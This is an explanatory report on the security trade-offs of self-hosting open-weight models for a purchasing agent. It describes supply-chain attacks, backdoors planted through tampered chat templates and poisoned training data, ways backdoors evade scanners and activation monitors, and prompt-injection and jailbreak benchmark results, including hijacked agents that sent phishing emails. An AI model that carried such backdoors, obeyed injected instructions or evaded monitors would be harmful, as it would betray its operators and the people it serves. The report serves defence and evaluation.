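GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) and *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) rate the first two flaws 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Nixpkgs Security Tracker notes that an attacker who could influence the repository could exploit the January flaw without access to the server's own interface. The March advisory explains that two earlier fixes had missed the affected code. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the June flaw. These records describe what an attacker could have done and don't report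 attacks on real companies.

Because the same kind of problem has needed several fixes, the manufacturer shouldn't rely on the setting alone. It can first load any new model on an isolated machine with no passwords or outbound connection, so malicious code would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

### A familiar name on the wrong file

Criminals have already used fake model repositories to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one that the security firm found on 7 May. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, copying its description almost word for word, and included a program that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. Users had to run that program, so a safe weight format would not have protected them.

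The repository was on Hugging Face's trending list when HiddenLayer found it, and Hugging Face has since removed it. It had gained more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes the researchers as saying the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". Nobody knows how many people ran the program. The case shows that a high download count is poor evidence that a model is safe.

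An attacker can take over a model's name and use it to distribute a different file. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that if the author deletes the account, someone else can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old address. Software that still fetches the model by name then gets the new owner's file. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, discovered this and warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* describes the researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks by criminals.

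Hash-pinning solves this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The manufacturer records the hash of the copy it tested, and its software rejects any file with a different hash, whatever the file's name. This also protects the company if someone later breaks into the download site, a realistic worry after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

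A matching hash proves that the file is the one the company tested, but not that the tests would have caught a problem. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, since only the holder of a private key can produce it. But a developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file.

### Instructions in the chat template

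A model's download usually includes a chat template, a small program that puts role markers around each message. It runs every time the model does and controls the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can hijack a model by changing this program without changing the weights.

They worked with GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights and template into one file. It is popular for quantised models, which store each number less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files. Developers usually publish only full-precision weights, and volunteers produce most of the quantised files. A company with modest hardware may therefore download its model from a stranger, even if it trusts the original developer.

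The tampered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts the attacker's instructions ahead of the company's system prompt. Otherwise it does exactly what the original did. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that can be hundreds of lines long.

Across 18 models, the trigger cut the average accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15%, and answers without it showed no measurable change. The researchers also ran 3,868 agent tasks from two benchmarks. The tampered template took over the agents' tool calls, and none of the benchmarks' injection defences they tested stopped it. The planted instructions don't pass through a filter on incoming messages, because the template adds them separately. The files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

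This was a demonstration, and the defence is fairly simple because a template is readable text. The manufacturer can replace it with the one the model's developer published, or compare the two line by line. A difference may be a volunteer's correction rather than an attack, but the 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so one that appears nowhere else is worth checking. The manufacturer could also download the full-precision weights and quantise them itself, so that it doesn't rely on a stranger's file.

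### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads a template. During training, a model can learn to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then do something an attacker chose. An attacker who can write part of the training data may be able to teach the model this behavior without having access to the model itself.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text it takes to backdoor a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.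 A backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length, which would be much harder to get onto the web unnoticed than 250.

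The pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

The headline number is applied more broadly than the evidence supports. The researchers tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test more complex behaviour, such as an agent emailing contracts when it sees a certain part number, which might take more examples. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened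 a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Poisoned web text also threatens models that a company rents, since their developers train on the web too, but hosting a model gives more people a chance to alter its weights. A volunteer who repackages the model could retrain it first. Someone could also plant a backdoor in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. *LoRAScan* (2026) tests detection methods on 75 adapters from a benchmark of backdoors, some of which make a model refuse requests or write negative text when a trigger appears. An adapter leaves the main model file unchanged, so it needs its own hash.

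If the manufacturer fine-tunes the model on old bids, it may add another risk, because suppliers wrote those bids. A supplier has less power than the attackers in these experiments because it controls only the bid, not the answer that the company's staff attach to it. Still, the results suggest that a large archive of honest bids wouldn't necessarily stop a few hundred bad ones from affecting the model.

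### Why inspection rarely finds a backdoor

Testing a model on ordinary work won't reveal a backdoor that ordinary work never triggers, and trying every possible trigger would take too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and a computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 32 years. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it gets a price slightly wrong.

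Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on three habits of backdoored models:

- They often memorise the poisoned examples, and feeding them the tokens of their own chat template can make them repeat fragments.
- They react to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's attention scores.
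- Many of them also respond to part of a trigger, sometimes to a single token.

The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious phrases in it, and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results are good, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

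Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Triggers for more varied behaviour, such as writing insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a model they assume to be clean until its internal activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts near that subject well above others, scoring 0.78 out of 1, against 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a model whose trigger was an artificial string. The tester needs a clean model and some prompts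 that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoor they had trained, so a scanner that depends on those signs may miss such a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests for backdoors using a statistic computed from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The statistic picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, though only in two small models. When the backdoor's training penalised the signs that the test relies on, the trigger could fall from the top of the test's ranking.

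A tester without the weights has much less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed six backdoored models their own answers to see whether they would output a trigger. They did so at rates of 0% to 7%, even though 80% of the user messages in their fine-tuning data had contained one. Access to the weights is an advantage of hosting a model, since a company that rents one usually doesn't have it.

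Theory suggests that inspection will never be enough, though one result is more hopeful. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger that is impossible in principle to reconstruct. But the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none.

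Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) argues that such an edit to one common kind of layer can look just like random noise. Telling the edit from noise would require solving a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

A provenance check can reveal tampering even when no test could find the backdoor. If the manufacturer can get the developer's original hash, it can tell at once that someone has altered the file. The hash doesn't help against a backdoor that the developer planted, or one that the model learned from web data without the developer knowing.

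A company can also monitor a running model for signs of a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that used activations to recognise when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knew about the classifier might train the backdoor to avoid it, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows how a backdoor's signal can be hard to detect. It studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Classifiers trained to recognise languages still labelled the triggered text as English through most of the network.

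### Servers that strangers can reach

Anyone who can send requests to a running inference server can try to exploit its flaws. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), published on 2 February, describes a flaw in vLLM's video handling that let an attacker take over a server running a video model by sending it a malicious request. A default installation required no password. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10 and the fixed version as 0.14.1.

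Ollama, a program for running models on almost any computer, had a flaw that let strangers read parts of the server's memory without logging in. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) relays a warning from Cyera, the security firm that found the flaw. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the memory could contain system prompts, access keys and other users' conversations, and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1. A company that had moved its model in-house to keep prompts private could have leaked them this way.

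Ollama's developers released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, about ten weeks before Cyera published the flaw on 5 May. Anyone who waited for a warning instead of updating routinely was still vulnerable when the attack became public.

Estimates of how many Ollama servers are open to the internet vary enormously:

| Who counted | Exposed servers | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, September 2025 | 1,139 | A search engine that recognised fewer of the servers than it does now |
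| Censys, about September 2025 | 10,600 | Left out likely honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up |
| An independent researcher, April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Repeated the Talos search after the search engine had improved |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,000 | Worldwide, with nearly a third in China |
| Cyera, May 2026 | About 300,000 | An estimate published with the flaw |

insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, which made the April count, thinks better indexing explains part of the 22-fold rise since September but not all of it. Censys' *Ollama Drama* shows how much decoys can distort such figures, having found many servers on Amazon's cloud that looked like honeypots. So nobody has a firm total, though even the lowest of the 2026 counts is far too high.

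Most of these machines probably don't belong to large companies. HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that 56% of them are on home internet connections. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the machines in SentinelLABS's count could produce tool calls. The danger from those calls depends on what other software acts on them.

Attackers are looking for such servers. HackingPassion reports that the security firm Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December and January, and that honeypots run by another firm, GreyNoise, recorded 91,000 between October 2025 and January 2026. Much of this traffic was reconnaissance, and visits to honeypots do no damage, but at this volume a server left open by accident is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

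Only the purchasing agent's harness needs to reach the manufacturer's model, so the manufacturer can block every other connection and require a password for that one. Keeping vLLM updated takes more discipline, since the four flaws described here needed four separate updates between January and June. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* also shows old mistakes recurring in new code. In one entry, the image and audio loading for a newly supported model lacked checks that vLLM's developers had added elsewhere after three earlier advisories. A provider's engineers would handle all this out of the manufacturer's sight, but a manufacturer that hosts its own model has to assign someone to do it.

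### The update that stole passwords

Installing every update immediately is also risky. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that gives developers one interface to many models, both their own and those hosted by a provider. A gateway often holds the access keys for all of these models, which makes it a good target for attackers.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two LiteLLM releases containing malware that stole passwords, keys and other sensitive files. The PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) traces the attack to a stolen publishing credential, exposed through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers were using to check their software.

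Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing one of the releases was enough to trigger the malware. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, the malicious packages went up at 10:39 UTC and the package site quarantined them at 13:38. A company that installed new releases automatically could have been infected in those three hours, but waiting a day to install them would have avoided the attack.

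LiteLLM's developers said that customers using their official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program, were unaffected because it pinned every component to an exact version (METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*). The manufacturer can pin software versions as well as model weights, and wait a few days before adopting a routine release, but move faster when an advisory describes a flaw that outsiders could reach. It would need the same policy if it rented its models, because companies also use gateways with outside providers.

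### Shared caches and stolen weights

When two prompts begin with the same text, an inference server can reuse its cached calculations for that opening, so the second answer starts sooner. A user who times the answers can sometimes work out that someone else recently sent a particular opening. Bugs can cause more serious leaks, and GitLab's list of vLLM advisories includes one on cross-user data. The manufacturer would share its cache only among its own staff, while a provider's customers may share one with strangers. The manufacturer can still give sensitive departments separate caches, though this would make some answers slower.

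An open-weight model becomes worth stealing once the manufacturer fine-tunes it on confidential contracts, because models memorise some of what they train on. A thief with a copy could query it indefinitely, and the company could neither log the queries nor cut off access. The flaws that let outsiders run code on a vLLM server could have put an attacker on the machine that holds the weights. Copying a full 54-gigabyte model might show up as unusual traffic, but an adapter that contains all the company's fine-tuning can be hundreds of times smaller, so its theft would probably be harder to notice.

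It is hard to predict how much a thief would recover, and none of the incidents described here is known to have involved stolen weights. The company can avoid most of the problem by leaving contracts out of the training data and letting the agent look them up. A contract store can check who is asking and delete a record when it expires, neither of which a model can reliably do once it has memorised a price.

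### Ordinary software risks, with one exception

Most of these risks are arguably familiar. Fake downloads, leaked publishing credentials and unpatched servers all existed long before language models, and the remedies are well known. Microsoft similarly treats tampered code as a well-understood risk, for which ordinary security practice and malware scanning are the first defence, but it considers poisoned weights a subtler risk. The record of real attacks also supports the view that most of the risks are familiar.

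| Risk | What has happened so far | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated repository | Criminals distributed malware | Check the author and pin the hash |
| Compromised gateway release | Attackers published malware that stole credentials | Pin versions and delay routine updates |
| Exposed inference server | Attackers probed servers and decoys | Block outside connections |
| Re-registered model name | Researchers demonstrated it on commercial products | Pin the hash |
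| Tampered chat template | Researchers demonstrated it on 18 models | Compare it with the developer's template |
| Backdoor in the weights | Researchers planted backdoors in test models | Limit what the model can do |

A company that already manages its own servers well can therefore handle most of the list with its existing staff and practices. Other companies will find hosting a model harder than they would expect from the price of the hardware.

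Backdoors are the exception because they can't reliably be found and patched. There is no faulty line of code to correct, a clean scan is weak evidence that the model is safe, and further training may not remove the behaviour. As of late 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of criminals using backdoored weights against an organisation. Criminals have easier methods, but this is also the kind of attack a victim would be least likely to identify.

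A backdoor could also make injection harder to spot. Suppose the manufacturer's model has a backdoor triggered by an odd but harmless-looking part number. A supplier who knows the trigger can put it in a bid. The bid contains no command or false statement, so a guard model has nothing to flag.

Such a bid could have made the original purchasing agent send contracts to a rival. In the rebuilt agent, it could only falsify the three numbers the model returns, because the design assumes an attacker controls the model, whether through a bid or the weights. The design doesn't cover malicious code on the inference server, which can act without going through the model, so the server needs its own isolation.

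## Is a self-hosted model easier or harder to hijack?

The purchasing agent reads the same material whether the manufacturer or a provider hosts the model. The bracket supplier's bid arrives by email, and the harness puts it in the context window. If the weights, harness, settings and filters were the same, the bid would be equally likely to hijack the agent in either case.

A private network doesn't help by itself either. Even if the company cuts the inference server off from the internet, a hijacked model can still leak the contracts, because the harness sends the email containing them. To protect the contracts, the company must also close the agent's outbound channels. A company that rents its model can do the same, except that it must keep the connection to the provider open.

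A company that starts hosting its own model usually also switches from a closed model to an open-weight one. It loses the provider's safeguards, and attackers can study a copy of the model. In return, the company can retrain the model, inspect its internals and keep it from changing.

### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has published the most relevant comparisons. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. It tested agents in a simulated environment, planting instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than US frontier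 models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

That is a large gap, but the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so it could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. CAISI also chose the models by country rather than openness, and the four US models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the DeepSeek results are closer to what a self-hosting company would get.

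CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes two hijacking tests of the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Both tests took place in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents.

The first test used 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, CAISI tried the attacks on a set of practice cases, picked the best one for each combination of four harmful tasks and three entry routes, and ran it on new cases. This imitates an attacker who rehearses before choosing what to send. None of the attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

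In the other test, a program searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to take more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The caution makes sense because this test covered only one harmful task and one entry route, with five runs of the search.

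CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' safeguards on and the open-weight models with no added safeguards. The comparison is useful for buyers because they would normally get the models in this form. But it can't show how much of the closed models' advantage came from the models themselves.

### Cisco's 92% measures jailbreaking

Articles about the security of open-weight models often quote an attack success rate of 92%. The figure comes from *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study of eight open-weight models. An automated attacker sent each model either a single message or a series of messages in a longer conversation, using methods such as role-play or gradual escalation from innocent requests. Another language model judged whether the answers broke the tested model's safety rules.

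Cisco later ran a similar study of 15 closed models, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The table combines all eight open-weight models with five of the closed ones, ordered by how often attacks in longer conversations succeeded.

| Model | Weights | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.1% | 7.9% |
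| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | Open | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20B | Open | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | Open | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.7% | 87.0% |
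| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 22.0% | 92.8% |

These rates mostly measure jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the model's own user. An attack succeeds if the model produces harmful content, reveals private information such as its system prompt, or bypasses a restriction meant to prevent misuse. The bracket supplier is not the model's user, so the 92.8% for Mistral's model is not the chance that a hostile bid would hijack an agent running on it.

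Even as a measure of jailbreaking, the table doesn't show a clear divide between open and closed models. Four of the open-weight models did better than Gemini 3 Pro. The two studies used different numbers of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

The study is more useful as evidence of model developers' priorities. Chang and colleagues note that Meta puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and that Mistral acknowledged its model had no moderation mechanisms. A company that downloads such a model may have to add protection that a provider would include. Cisco sells such protection and so benefits from this conclusion, but Meta's and Mistral's own statements support it.

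CAISI points out that owners can also remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether. That makes open-weight models easier for their owners to misuse, but a supplier who can only send email can't change the manufacturer's copy.

### Rehearsing on a public copy

Anyone, including the bracket supplier, can download an open-weight model. The supplier could build an imitation purchasing agent on its own computer, try thousands of wordings and send only the one that worked best. The manufacturer would never see the failed attempts, so the warning signs David C suggests looking for, such as repeated failed tool calls, might not appear in its logs.

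An attacker can also test attacks against a closed model by paying for access. But every attempt passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can limit the rate of requests, notice a pattern and close the account.

Having the weights also makes the search more efficient, because the attacker's software can calculate which changes to the text would make the model more likely to follow the injected instructions, instead of trying changes to see what works. In Penman's tests, this kind of search often beat a defence that had stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo.

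The rehearsal won't match the real agent exactly, because the supplier doesn't know the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the rival bids, and may not know which model the company uses. Keeping these details private makes the attack harder, but the supplier can guess from a short list of popular models and look for wording that works on several of them.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the three-week injection contest described earlier, attacks that beat the more robust of the 13 frontier models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. This suggests that an attack developed on a weak public model would often fail against a strong closed one. A company that downloads a weak model is exposed both to attacks developed on that model and to attacks developed against stronger ones.

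### Safeguards that stay with the provider

A provider can screen incoming text, check tool calls and watch for attacks across all its customers. These measures can make a large difference, as Anthropic's browser tests showed.

None of this comes with downloaded model weights. The manufacturer has to install a guard model, decide what happens to flagged messages and assign someone to read the alerts. Several guard models are free to download, so the software isn't the main obstacle. But attackers can download them too and test attacks on the filter and the main model together. The manufacturer also sees only attacks on itself, while a provider that discovers a new attack on one customer can protect the others.

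This advantage depends on what the company rents. A provider may build some safeguards only into its own browser agent or assistant, so a customer that calls the bare model from its own harness doesn't get them. That customer would have to rebuild much of what a company hosting its own model would.

### Training a downloaded model to resist

The strongest argument for self-hosting is that the owner can change the model. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and UC Berkeley, describes a way to train open-weight models to ignore planted instructions.

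The training data consists of ordinary requests with an unrelated instruction inserted into the material the model has to work on. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The original model writes two answers for each example, one with only the legitimate request in front of it (a recipe) and one with only the planted instruction (an answer about yoga). Training then makes the recipe more likely and the yoga answer less likely, by reducing this quantity:

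*loss = −log σ(β(g − b))*

Here *g* measures how much more likely the good answer has become since training began, and *b* measures the same for the bad answer. Each is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The function *σ* turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. The loss is small when *g* is much larger than *b*.

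The placement of the planted instruction in training matters a great deal. The earlier version, *SecAlign* (2024), always put it at the end of the data, and the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent was often the user's own request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way resisted every attack on AgentDojo but completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks. The new version puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning.

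The table shows results on AgentDojo, including some closed models that Chen and colleagues tested for reference. Attack success is again a share of attacked tasks.

| Model | Weights | Attack success, as supplied | Attack success, hardened | Ordinary completion, as supplied | Ordinary completion, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.2% | – | 80.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 2.3% | – | 92.8% | – |
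| GPT-4o | Closed | 20.4% | – | 79.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 27.9% | – | 63.9% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 3.4% | 0.7% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 4.9% | 1.2% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 14.7% | 1.9% | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 26.7% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

Hardening brought the two models with the highest hijacking rates down to about the level of Gemini 3 Pro, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed many more tasks after the training because it stopped looping or failing to make tool calls. The researchers don't know why the training had this effect, and the other models didn't show the same improvement. None of the training examples involved agents, so a company might not need to collect attacks on its own tools before hardening a model.

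Those attacks were fixed, though, and the hardened models did much worse against attackers who adapted. On a simpler test without tools, an attacker who used the weights to optimise the planted text succeeded 98.1% of the time against the original Llama 3.3 70B and 47.1% against the hardened version. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack nearly always succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues accept that their method doesn't solve prompt injection. The method also depends on the harness to mark outside text correctly.

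Meta has published hardened models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Using one saves a company the training, but attackers can test their attacks on exactly the same weights. If the manufacturer trained its own version and kept the weights private, outsiders could refine their attacks only on the original model, though those attacks might still work on the private one. Newer training methods such as PIPETTE look stronger against adaptive attacks, and a self-hosting company can use those too.

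### Looking inside the model and keeping it fixed

An owner can also read the model's internal activations while it works, which providers normally don't allow. A detector could record the activations before and after the model reads a bid and check for a shift away from the buyer's task. Experiments by Ye and colleagues give some reason to think this could work, because a classifier applied to a model's activations helped predict which attacks would succeed.

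That result shows that activations contain a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a finished detector would still work against an attacker who tried to evade it. An attacker with the same weights could train a similar detector and look for text that gets past it. Activations may also reveal little about a bid that simply states a false purchasing policy, since the model would still be doing the buyer's task.

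Self-hosting adds less to logging, because the harness can record prompts, tool calls and answers wherever the model runs. The owner of a self-hosted model can also keep its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return their models' reasoning partly in encrypted form. The full reasoning could help an investigator find the point where a hijacked agent began to follow a supplier's instruction.

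Another advantage of self-hosting is version pinning, which means running exactly the same model until the owner decides to change it. If the manufacturer tests its agent against 500 hostile bids in January, the results still apply in June. A provider may also offer fixed versions, but it can retire them or change the filters around them.

Settings can matter as much as weights, so pinning the weights isn't enough. SiliconANGLE reports that switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of Cisco's multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. The manufacturer should also pin the reasoning mode, system prompt, chat template and compression level. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and checked that it could reproduce the developer's scores on two benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution for any company that runs a compressed model, but those benchmarks didn't measure hijacking,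 so the company would need to repeat its injection tests as well.

A pinned model also keeps its weaknesses. Attackers can practice against it for years, while a provider may replace a hosted model with one that resists injection better. The January results remain accurate for the 500 bids the company tried, but they become less representative of what an attacker might send.

### Openness, size, age or training?

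The AgentDojo results suggest that training matters more than openness against fixed attacks. Hardening cut attack success against Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the model's size, age and design stayed the same. Two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were easier to hijack than Llama 3.3 70B as downloaded. Newer closed models did far better, but they differ from the older ones in too many ways for age alone to explain the improvement.

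A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Qwen3.6-27B as against Qwen3-4B. The models come from different generations, and some attacks on the smaller one may have failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task, just as it failed at most of the user's tasks. Still, a company that replaces a small model with a more capable one could see more attacks succeed.

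Measuring a model's capability is a poor substitute for testing how easily it can be hijacked. In the contest with 13 frontier models, CAISI found no uniform relationship between a model's capability and how often attackers hijacked it. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability, and in July it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a model then about seven months old. These estimates do not establish that open-weight models are also seven or eight months behind in resisting injection.

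The best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably still easier to hijack than the best closed ones. The main evidence is that CAISI's search for tailored attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, than against closed models. That evidence is already becoming dated, as Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, has since beaten GLM-5.2 at developing software exploits in tests that NIST published. However, no public hijacking comparison seems to include Kimi K3.

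Several other comparisons also seem to be missing:

- closed models without their providers' safeguards against open-weight models, under the same tailored attacks
- a hardened open-weight model against a current closed one, with an equally determined attacker
- the same open weights on a provider's service and on a company's own servers, each with its usual filters.

The last of these tests would come closest to measuring the effect of hosting itself. Until someone runs it, claims that self-hosting makes a model more or less safe against injection are claims about which model a company chooses and the system it builds around that model.

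### Three versions of the purchasing agent

Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 of the manufacturer's messages is hostile, which makes 20.8 a year, and that the inbox has no filter. The table applies the AgentDojo rates to the original purchasing agent, with its contract search and email tools. The self-hosted example is Qwen3.6-27B because its 54 gigabytes of weights would suit a company with modest hardware.

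| Arrangement | Model in the test | Attack success | Expected hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | GPT-5 | 0.2% | One in about 24 years |
| Self-hosted, as downloaded | Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% | Five or six a year |
| Self-hosted and hardened | Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | One in about two years |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact numbers. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, which may have made it easier to hijack. Tests of the same model by He and colleagues also showed that its resistance depends heavily on the attack. GPT-5 had OpenAI's own defences and is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

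**A hosted frontier model** is the hardest of the three to hijack, on present evidence. The supplier has to practice its attack through paid access, without the weights, and any provider safeguards are already in place. But the manufacturer can't inspect the model and has to repeat its tests whenever the provider changes something. The risk is still high enough that the manufacturer shouldn't give the agent all its old permissions and rely on the model to refuse injected instructions.

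A self-hosted model used as downloaded is easier to hijack unless it is one of the more resistant models. The supplier can test attacks on an exact copy, and the manufacturer has no filter or monitoring until it builds them. A stronger model such as GLM-5.2 would narrow the gap, but it needs far more hardware than a 27-billion-parameter model.

A self-hosted and hardened model could resist ordinary attacks almost as well as the hosted one, particularly with private training, a guard model and monitored alerts. It is uncertain how well it would resist a supplier who adapts their attacks. PIPETTE held up well against a modest adaptive attacker, but there is no comparable test of a current hosted model. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the hardening each time it adopted a new model.

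The differences matter much less for the rebuilt purchasing agent, where a hijacked model can only falsify the three numbers it returns for each bid.

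## How should an organisation decide where an agent's model runs?

A bid that hijacks the rebuilt purchasing agent can do little damage, so the manufacturer can choose where to run that agent's model mostly for reasons other than prompt injection. It should decide separately for each workload, meaning one job that a model does with a particular set of data and permissions. One arrangement for the whole company would probably protect some workloads more than they need and others too little.

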